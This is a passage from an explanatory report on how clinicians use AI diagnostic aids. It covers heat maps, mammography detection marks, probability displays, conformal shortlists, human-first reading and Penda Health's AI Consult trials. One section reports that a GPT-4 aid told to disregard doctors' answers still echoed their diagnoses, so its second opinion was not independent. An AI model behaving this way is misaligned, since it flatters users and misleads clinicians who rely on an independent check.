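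All participants saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a biased model in three others. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heat maps as well. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
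| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The heat maps therefore showed the kind of warning sign their supporters hope for, but most of the harm from the model's bias remained.

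The heat maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have increased the harm or reduced it considerably. Even at the top of that range, about a third of the harm would remain. The comparison with unaided accuracy is slightly less reliable than the one between the two groups because, as The Hospitalist reports, the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected accuracy on the later ones.

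A clinician might miss the warning because they have to work out from colour on the spine that the model may be estimating the patient's age, and that age is a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia. These participants were also not radiologists. Even good models often produce heat maps that spill over healthy tissue, so an experienced user has some reason to ignore colour in the wrong place.

Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

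Simple boxes had a clearer effect in a randomised experiment at Johns Hopkins University but did not help people catch errors. In 2022, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of them. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

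| Doctors' accuracy | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All cases | 75.7% | 70.7% |

The boxes made doctors more likely to accept correct advice, which raised their overall accuracy. When the advice was wrong, doctors got only about a quarter of the diagnoses right whether or not they saw boxes, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance. Doctors who saw boxes also tended to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification".

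Every group got an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better than advice with no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a high-performing AI, and real heat maps are often less precise. When the advice was right, boxes helped more than the typical X-ray did only when the AI's stated confidence was low for radiologists, and only when it was high for the other doctors.

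People might still learn to use overlays better, since Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better results in experiments where participants learned the correct answers. But a doctor would need to see many of the model's mistakes to learn what a misleading overlay looks like.

### What happens to findings without a mark?

Breast screening services used detection marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) well before modern deep learning. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied one such system, R2 ImageChecker, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. In earlier evaluations it had marked about 90% of cancers, but it put an average of 2.06 marks on each woman's set of images.

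At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,060 marks. If 8 of the women had cancer, and each cancer was visible in both views of the breast, at most about 16 marks would be on a cancer, so readers would have to dismiss nearly all the marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

The marks still seem to have influenced decisions. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that readers were more likely to call back healthy women whose images had larger marks. But the larger marks may have been on more suspicious-looking tissue, so this does not prove that mark size affected the readers.

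In an early study, Freer and Ulissey found that computer-aided detection (CAD) increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%, while the share of women called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that their study had very few readers, and cites later work by Fenton and Lehman, among others, that found little benefit for cancer detection. Many radiologists disputed such findings at the time. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection*, they criticised the design of one unfavourable study but agreed that misuse of CAD was a worry.

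One misuse of marks is to treat an unmarked area as safe. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the computer-aided detection (CAD) marks, and radiologists must not dismiss a suspicious finding because CAD did not mark it.

Alberdi and colleagues examined what readers do when a cancer is not marked. They gave 20 British mammogram readers 60 cases with computer-aided detection, including 30 cancers. The system had missed 20 of the cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only other areas. The researchers told the readers to look at the images as usual before looking at the marks. The readers caught only 52% of the cancers, which surprised the researchers.

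To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. This second group caught significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those that CAD had failed to mark correctly. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. However, 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so a shortage of radiologists cannot explain the first group's poor results.

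This matches the newer eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers' sensitivity fell sharply on cancers that modern AI software had left unmarked. The two experiments are more than 20 years apart and used very different software, so the problem is unlikely to have been only a flaw in early CAD.

Kunar found a similar pattern in people with no medical background who learned to search for cancers in mammograms. They missed the fewest cancers when a mark was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no mark. When participants searched each image before the marks appeared, they missed fewer cancers overall (21% instead of 29%). But the delay made no clear difference for cancers without a mark, the kind they missed most often.

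A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by not looking at it or by looking and dismissing it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes evidence for dismissal. When a mark was in the wrong place, participants were more likely to find a cancer and then call it benign, though not in every experiment from the same laboratory. If dismissal is part of the problem, asking readers to search the whole image again would only partly solve it.

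Readers can reasonably take some reassurance from a missing mark. Suppose CAD leaves 10% of cancers and 30% of healthy women's mammograms without any marks. The absence of marks would then cut the odds of cancer to a third. For an average woman in screening, the risk would fall from 8 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000. But if a reader has noticed a shadow and thinks it has a 20% chance of being cancer, the missing mark would lower that chance only to about 8%, which is ten times the average woman's risk. And if CAD tends to miss the same faint cancers that readers find difficult, the missing mark should reassure the reader even less.

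Changing how the software presents its findings may help, but the findings still influence the people reading the images. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a message beside the mammogram, because marks capture attention and cover some of the tissue. Changes to the message still affected how well people detected cancers. Before adopting software that marks images, a hospital should therefore ask how often readers find the cancers that the software fails to mark, both when they use the software and when they don't.

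## Should the aid give an answer, a probability, a shortlist or reasons?

After analysing a photograph of a dark spot on the skin, a model can present its result in several ways besides marking the image. Each gives the user something different to check.

| Form of advice | Example | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Melanoma | Whether it matches their own diagnosis |
| Probabilities | Melanoma 60%, mole 30%, other 10% | How the model rates their own diagnosis |
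| Shortlist | Melanoma or mole | Whether their own diagnosis is on the list |
| Answer with reasons | Melanoma, because the border is irregular | Whether the border is irregular, and whether that matters |
| Evidence only | Features for and against each diagnosis | Each piece of evidence |

### One model, three displays

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared several of these forms using the same model, so differences in its accuracy cannot explain the results. The model sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. The researchers presented its output in three ways:

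- a probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images, namely the four closest matches for each diagnosis from a collection of known cases

A fourth display used no AI and showed how often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They diagnosed images in batches of 28, first without help and then with one of the displays. The seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points (95% CI 11.5 to 15.2). The human raters' frequencies helped too, but the malignancy probability and the similar images did not.

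The malignancy probability likely failed because someone who learns that a lesion has an 84% chance of being malignant still has to choose between three malignant diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that this display might suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer images as the test went on.

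The model alone was right 77.7% of the time, averaged across the seven diagnoses. This average is the fair comparison because every batch contained four images of each diagnosis. Participants who saw the probabilities therefore did about as well as if they had always copied the model's first choice, which is augmentation without synergy. Combining the model's probabilities with the pooled answers of groups of people gave the right diagnosis 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the model alone on those images.

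However, participants used more than the model's first choice. When they disagreed with it, they usually kept their own diagnosis only if the model ranked it second or third. They were also more likely to switch when the model gave their diagnosis a much lower probability than its first choice. They could not have made these comparisons if the model had given only one answer.

The most experienced participants gained 13.4 points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but nothing when they were confident (−0.7 points, 95% CI −6.8 to 5.4). Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. That suggestion is based on only 15 experts, whose confidence the researchers inferred from how quickly they answered.

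### When the probabilities mislead

In a further experiment with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the probabilities. When the model favoured the right diagnosis, they swapped the numbers so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Genuine probabilities improved participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, while the altered ones reduced it by 6.3. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable to the altered probabilities.

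Each test contained only two altered images among 17, so participants had little chance to learn that something was wrong. A high probability also looks the same whether or not the model has made a mistake. Users can compare the model's ranking with their own opinion, but they have to go back to the image to find out which is right.

### How a shortlist gets its guarantee

Users also have to decide how much weight to give a probability, which the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did badly. A shortlist reduces this work because users only have to choose between the remaining options.

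Researchers call such a shortlist a *prediction set*. They often build it with *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past cases to make the list contain the right answer at a chosen rate:

1. Take *n* past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
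3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold, *q*.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score would be no higher than *q*.

With *f*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives to answer *y*, the shortlist is

*C* = all answers *y* for which 1 − *f*(*y*) ≤ *q*

Suppose a clinic has nine past cases and wants shortlists that contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time, so α is 0.2. The cases' scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The cutoff is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. The shortlist therefore includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

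| | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new patient | 85% | 10% | 5% | Melanoma |
| Second new patient | 45% | 35% | 20% | Melanoma or mole |

The method works because a new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among the nine old scores. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than 0.70, so the list includes the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A real clinic would use hundreds of past cases, which would make the threshold more stable.

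The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the past ones, for instance because the clinic has started taking referrals from another hospital. It also applies only to the average across all patients. If 80% of a clinic's patients have light skin, its shortlists could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them and only 70% of the other patients, and still reach 90% overall.

### Do shortlists make people more accurate?

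In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested shortlists in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 online participants. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, a second always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal shortlists. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

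In all three tasks, conformal shortlists made people more accurate than fixed lists of three answers or no help did. On the Reddit comments, for instance, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal shortlists and 55.4% with fixed lists. Conformal shortlists were also shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length showed how uncertain the model was.

Much of the advantage came from cases where the shortlist had only one entry. A one-entry shortlist in effect gives an answer and signals that the model is fairly sure of it. No group in the trial saw the model's single best answer with its probability, so the trial cannot show that a shortlist is better than that simpler display.

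People with shortlists outperformed both unaided people and the model alone only in the photograph task, where unaided people were already more accurate than the model. In the other two tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with shortlists. It was right 67.2% of the time on the Reddit comments. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many other kinds of aid.

Participants could choose an answer that was not on the list, and they did so about as often as the lists were wrong. When the lists contained the right answer 92% of the time, for example, participants chose from them 92% of the time. But the cases in which they rejected the list were not necessarily those in which it was wrong. In the photograph task, the shortlists tended to lower people's accuracy on objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

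### Should people have to choose from the list?

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared strict shortlists, where people had to pick from the list, with lenient ones that also offered "Other". The 2,751 online participants labelled distorted photographs from the collection that Steyvers and colleagues had used. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Across the range of useful settings, people did better when they had to choose from the list.

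*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) explains why letting people choose answers outside the list did not help. People sometimes found the right answer when the list omitted it, but more often they got the answer wrong when the list included it. Similarly, the radiologists who read knee scans made more bad overrides than good ones.

A strict list also needs the right length. A shorter list makes the choice easier but leaves out the right answer more often. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had 120 past cases, which gave them 120 possible thresholds for setting the list's length, and testing each one on people would take a long time. They instead assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contained it. They could then infer from one response what would have happened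 under at least half of the remaining thresholds. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but participants were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

A strict shortlist, which the doctor must choose from, can cause misdiagnoses. If it contains the right diagnosis for 95% of patients, the doctor will be wrong about the other 5%, including any whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call these added mistakes *counterfactual harm*. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a strict list prevents 60 of a doctor's mistakes but rules out the right diagnosis in 20 cases that the doctor would have got right. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, but those 20 patients are worse off.

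Their method lets a designer limit how often this happens. On data from two studies with human participants, there was a trade-off between limiting the harm and raising accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person and the AI build the shortlist together. The joint lists were better than those from either alone, but that does not guarantee a better final choice.

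Strict lists would also conflict with the European breast imaging recommendations, which let radiologists overrule an AI. When a strict list is wrong, the user cannot correct it. The evidence for strict lists comes from online workers naming everyday objects, who had no medical history or other private information that might justify choosing an answer outside the list.

### The best shortlist may leave out the likeliest answer

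Conformal prediction builds a shortlist without accounting for which answers people confuse. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers that have true probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first is correct, the person guesses at random among the answers on the list. When the second or third is correct, the person sometimes mistakes it for the first, but never confuses the second with the third.

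| Shortlist | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 40% |
| First and second | 41% |
| All three | 49% |
| Second and third | 60% |

The best list contains only the two less likely answers, because the person can always tell them apart when the most likely answer is absent. Conformal prediction adds answers in order of probability, so it would never produce this list.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally hard in general, so they propose a faster method that adds whichever answer most improves the person's expected accuracy. On the most distorted photographs, accuracy was 87.4% with this method, compared with 86.0% with the best conformal lists and 60.3% without help. However, the test used simulated people, based on the errors that real people had made when working alone. The method has not yet been shown to help real users, who may choose differently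 once they see a shortlist.

The example also shows the danger of judging a shortlist by average accuracy. If the first answer were melanoma and the other two were harmless, the list with the best average accuracy would make the doctor miss every melanoma. A medical version would have to count some mistakes as much worse than others.

### Telling users when the model is unsure

A simpler display gives the model's answer and indicates whether to rely on it. At the 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America, researchers presented a system that sorts mammogram predictions into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain. Radiologists should rely on their own assessment when a prediction is uncertain. Researchers have also tried the three-zone format in fact-checking.

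*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports mean sensitivity of 95% with the three zones (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Specificity and overall AUC did not differ significantly.

These results appear to come from human readers rather than from the model alone, because they include unassisted reading and one of the researchers, Manisha Bahl, calls for "larger reader studies". But Hall does not say this outright or give the number of readers or mammograms. The test was also very unlike ordinary screening. About a third of the women whom unassisted readers cleared had cancer, compared with 2 in 979 in the example at the start of this report, so roughly half of all the women in the test must have had cancer.

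The figures also do not show whether the zones reduced automation bias, because they do not separate out the cases where the AI was wrong. Overall sensitivity could rise solely because readers followed correct advice more often.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that, in a Dutch study, a reading strategy based on AI confidence would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. The researchers applied the strategy to more than 40,000 past examinations, so the study does not show how radiologists behave when they see that a model is unsure.

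An uncertainty display helps only with the mistakes it flags as uncertain. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and the display flags 70 of them. The radiologist has a reason to look harder at those 70, but the display presents the other 30 as reliable. If that makes the radiologist less careful, those 30 mistakes could become harder to catch. A hospital testing such a system should therefore measure how often radiologists correct the mistakes that the display doesn't flag, as well as how accurate they are overall.

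A second source of information, such as the ratings from other language models in the later chatbot trial, may catch some of these, unless the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Reasons that are easy to check

Reasons may not help people judge whether the model is right, though they seem to offer a way to check it, which a probability doesn't. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, boxes on chest X-rays also made doctors accept correct advice more often but didn't help them reject wrong advice.

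One explanation is that many reasons are no easier to check than the original case. Suppose an aid warns a doctor against a prescription because the patient already takes a drug that interacts with it. The doctor can confirm this from the medication list in seconds. If an aid instead diagnoses melanoma "because the border is irregular", the doctor has to judge the border and decide how much it matters, which is much of the work of making the diagnosis. A busy doctor may skip that work and accept the answer because the reason sounds sensible.

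On this view, a reason improves decisions when checking it takes less effort than solving the case and would give a different result if the AI were wrong. A doctor can confirm at a glance that a lesion has an irregular border, but if many harmless lesions have one too, the check does little to show whether the diagnosis is right.

Tschandl and colleagues give an example of a reason that people could check for themselves. Their model was better than people at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, growths caused by sun damage. Heat maps suggested that it was using the skin around the growth, which is always sun-damaged in these cases. The researchers taught 189 medical students to look there, and the share of these growths that the students diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

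The students took the test before and after the lesson, so practice could explain some of the gain. But practice would probably have helped with the other diagnoses too, and nearly all of the rise in overall accuracy, from 55.2% to 59.1%, came from these growths, which made up 6 of the 25 test images. The students could now use this clue without the AI, although researchers first had to turn the heat maps into something the students could learn.

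Telling users about an AI's weaknesses can also make checking easier, because they can focus on the cases that need it. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, warnings helped people with the woodpeckers, which they could tell apart, but didn't clearly help with the hotel reviews, which they probably had no good way of checking.

Laboratory experiments may underestimate how much reasons can help, partly because they rarely tell participants the right answers. In addition, Hullman and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, argue that some experiments do not give even a perfectly rational participant enough information to identify the correct response. Failing to catch an AI's mistakes in such an experiment does not show that a participant reasons badly. Many real users also lack this information, so a better explanation would have to give them information they can verify.

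### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that aids give evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of making recommendations. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma could ask the aid for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for a harmless mole. The dermatologist would weigh the evidence and decide.

This design doesn't give people a finished answer that they can accept without thinking. It also gives them evidence against their own first idea. Because they have to compare the hypotheses themselves, they do more of the reasoning.

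It has several possible weaknesses. A user might ask only about the diagnosis they already favour. The same model produces the evidence about every hypothesis, so if it misreads an image, all of that evidence may be misleading. If the aid lists five points for melanoma and one against, most users will treat that as a recommendation anyway. Withholding the model's overall judgment also deprives users of useful information when the model is more accurate than they are.

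The similar images in the skin lesion experiment were a crude version of this idea. Participants could compare the lesion with examples of all seven diagnoses, but received no recommendation. The images did not improve accuracy, whereas the same model's probabilities did. This is only weak evidence against Miller's proposal, because participants had to work out for themselves which features supported or contradicted a diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues note that other ways of retrieving images might work better, and cite a pathology study in which tools for refining the search made it more useful.

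Time is likely to remain a problem even with better evidence. At the speeds in the skin lesion experiment, a dermatologist who examined 60 lesions in a day would spend about 12 minutes more using similar images than using probabilities. The extra time may be reasonable for a few difficult cases, but participants used the images less as the experiment went on, which suggests that many people would not keep consulting them for every patient.

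## Should people commit to a view before they see the AI's?

A dermatologist can diagnose a spot on the skin before seeing a model's probabilities, or see the spot and the probabilities together. She gets the same information either way, but if she diagnoses first, she has her own opinion to compare with the model's.

The main argument for having people commit to a view first (human-first reading) is that it keeps the two judgments independent. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, so agreement is a reason to be more confident in the answer. If the doctor just adopts the model's answer, they will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time.

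Human-first reading also gives a hospital a record of first judgments, which it needs to tell good overrides from bad ones. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with AI advice still declined only 7% of the time. A form that asks for a first judgment should let people say they are unsure, so that the record can capture doubt that they might not express after seeing the AI's advice.

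One drawback of committing first is that people have to return to a case they had finished, which may take time. They may also anchor on their first answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing led to better outcomes.

### Radiologists who hardly changed their answers

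Fogliato and colleagues studied whether seeing an AI's assessment first affected the judgments of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle next to those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

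Those eight revised 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their first answer about 95% of the time, so in effect they read the X-rays without AI.

| | AI from the start | AI after a first reading | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% | |
| Findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| False alarms | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
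| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% | |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% | |

*Only for findings on which radiologists usually agree.

Seeing the AI's output from the start seems to have made radiologists a little more accurate when the AI was right and a little less accurate when it was wrong. The overall difference was too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Only 7% of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%, higher than either group.

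The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% cutoff. The chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the cutoff when the triangles were visible from the start, and by 11 points when they appeared later. The second group had given nearly all its answers before seeing any triangles, so its jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The other 13 points seem to be the effect of the triangles. The triangles mostly affected the reporting of minor findings. The two groups reported almost the same share of the AI-flagged findings that needed urgent care (67% and 65%).

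Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so committing first did not take longer. But the radiologists who committed first called the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also seemed less troubled by disagreeing with the AI. When they reported a finding that it had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. With so few radiologists, these last two differences are only suggestive. But they fit the clinical review by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians gained more from AI when they saw its output together with the case.

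### Making people stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested people who had much less reason to trust their first answers than radiologists do after years of practice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

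Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which aim to make people think before they accept advice:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to answer first, and could then change their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

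| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that the share of right answers on the other meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. Participants apparently rejected more of the AI's correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice.

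On questions the AI got wrong, people with the AI did much worse than people without it, even with forcing. The three designs did not differ significantly, which is surprising for the one in which participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. Many of them must have chosen the right ingredient and then given it up. The veterinary radiologists had the opposite problem and hardly revised anything.

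Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On the meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of decisions with both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to replace (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers), so the evidence of unequal benefit is mixed.

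Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. On average, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less willing to use the system, but these differences were not significant. However, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This could be because trusting people copy more answers, so it does not prove that a design must be unpleasant to work. Still, a hospital should not choose between designs by asking users which they prefer.

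### When the AI copies the doctor

A person and a language model can each anchor on the other's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answers and the case into the chat, and could revise their answers after reading the AI's response. The AI also compared the two analyses and commented on each diagnosis.

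| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before AI help | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after AI help | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 3.0 points higher than those who saw it second, but the difference was not significant (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They also spent slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though this could be due to chance.

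Unlike the radiologists, doctors who answered first did revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group reviewed its answers without AI, so part of that gain may come from having a second look. The form of the advice may also have helped, since a comment on the doctor's own diagnosis is harder to ignore than a red triangle.

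But the AI's second opinion was often not independent, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, and in only 3% when the AI had. Developers can avoid this by sending the model the case without the doctor's answer, storing its response, and revealing it once the doctor has committed.

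### A safety net in Nairobi

Asking doctors for a first judgment on every case is wasteful if they usually agree with the AI. An aid can instead run in the background and interrupt only when it detects a likely error. The largest test of this idea took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship.

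The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used it in 47% of visits over three months in 2024. Reviewers examined 1,469 of these visits and found that clinicians changed nothing in 62% of them. The AI made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the reviewed visits, and clinicians wholly or partly adopted them in 67. Requiring clinicians to ask for advice, one of the three forcing designs, evidently did not ensure that they examined it.

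The second version works without a request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it runs whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medication. GPT-4o checks what the clinician has written and returns one of three colours, on average in under three seconds:

- *Green* means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
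- *Yellow* means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- *Red* means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

An AI that comments on a diagnosis the clinician has already typed provides human-first reading without a separate step. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The AI displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

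Small differences in timing mattered. Penda considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. An early version showed nothing when there was no problem, which left clinicians waiting in case a warning was coming, and the green check mark solved that.

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in 15 clinics and compared almost 40,000 visits. For the other half, the software ran but hid its alerts, so the researchers knew what it would have flagged. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and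 treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

These results come from the study's last seven weeks. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues coach each other, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. After that, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the other group. The later results therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it.

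The raters also judged care only from written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better, and pairs of raters agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

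### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fewer errors on paper lead to better health for patients. The randomised trial ran at Penda between April and July 2025, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. It counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

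Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but cannot rule out a modest one. Independent reviewers linked none of the six deaths or 27 hospitalisations to the tool.

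As in the earlier study, reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI more highly. This did not clearly improve patients' health, perhaps because nearly all of them recovered anyway and because clinicians did not take much of the advice. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5%, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. Experts considered about 92% of this advice mostly or entirely sound.

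### Why clinicians ignore alerts

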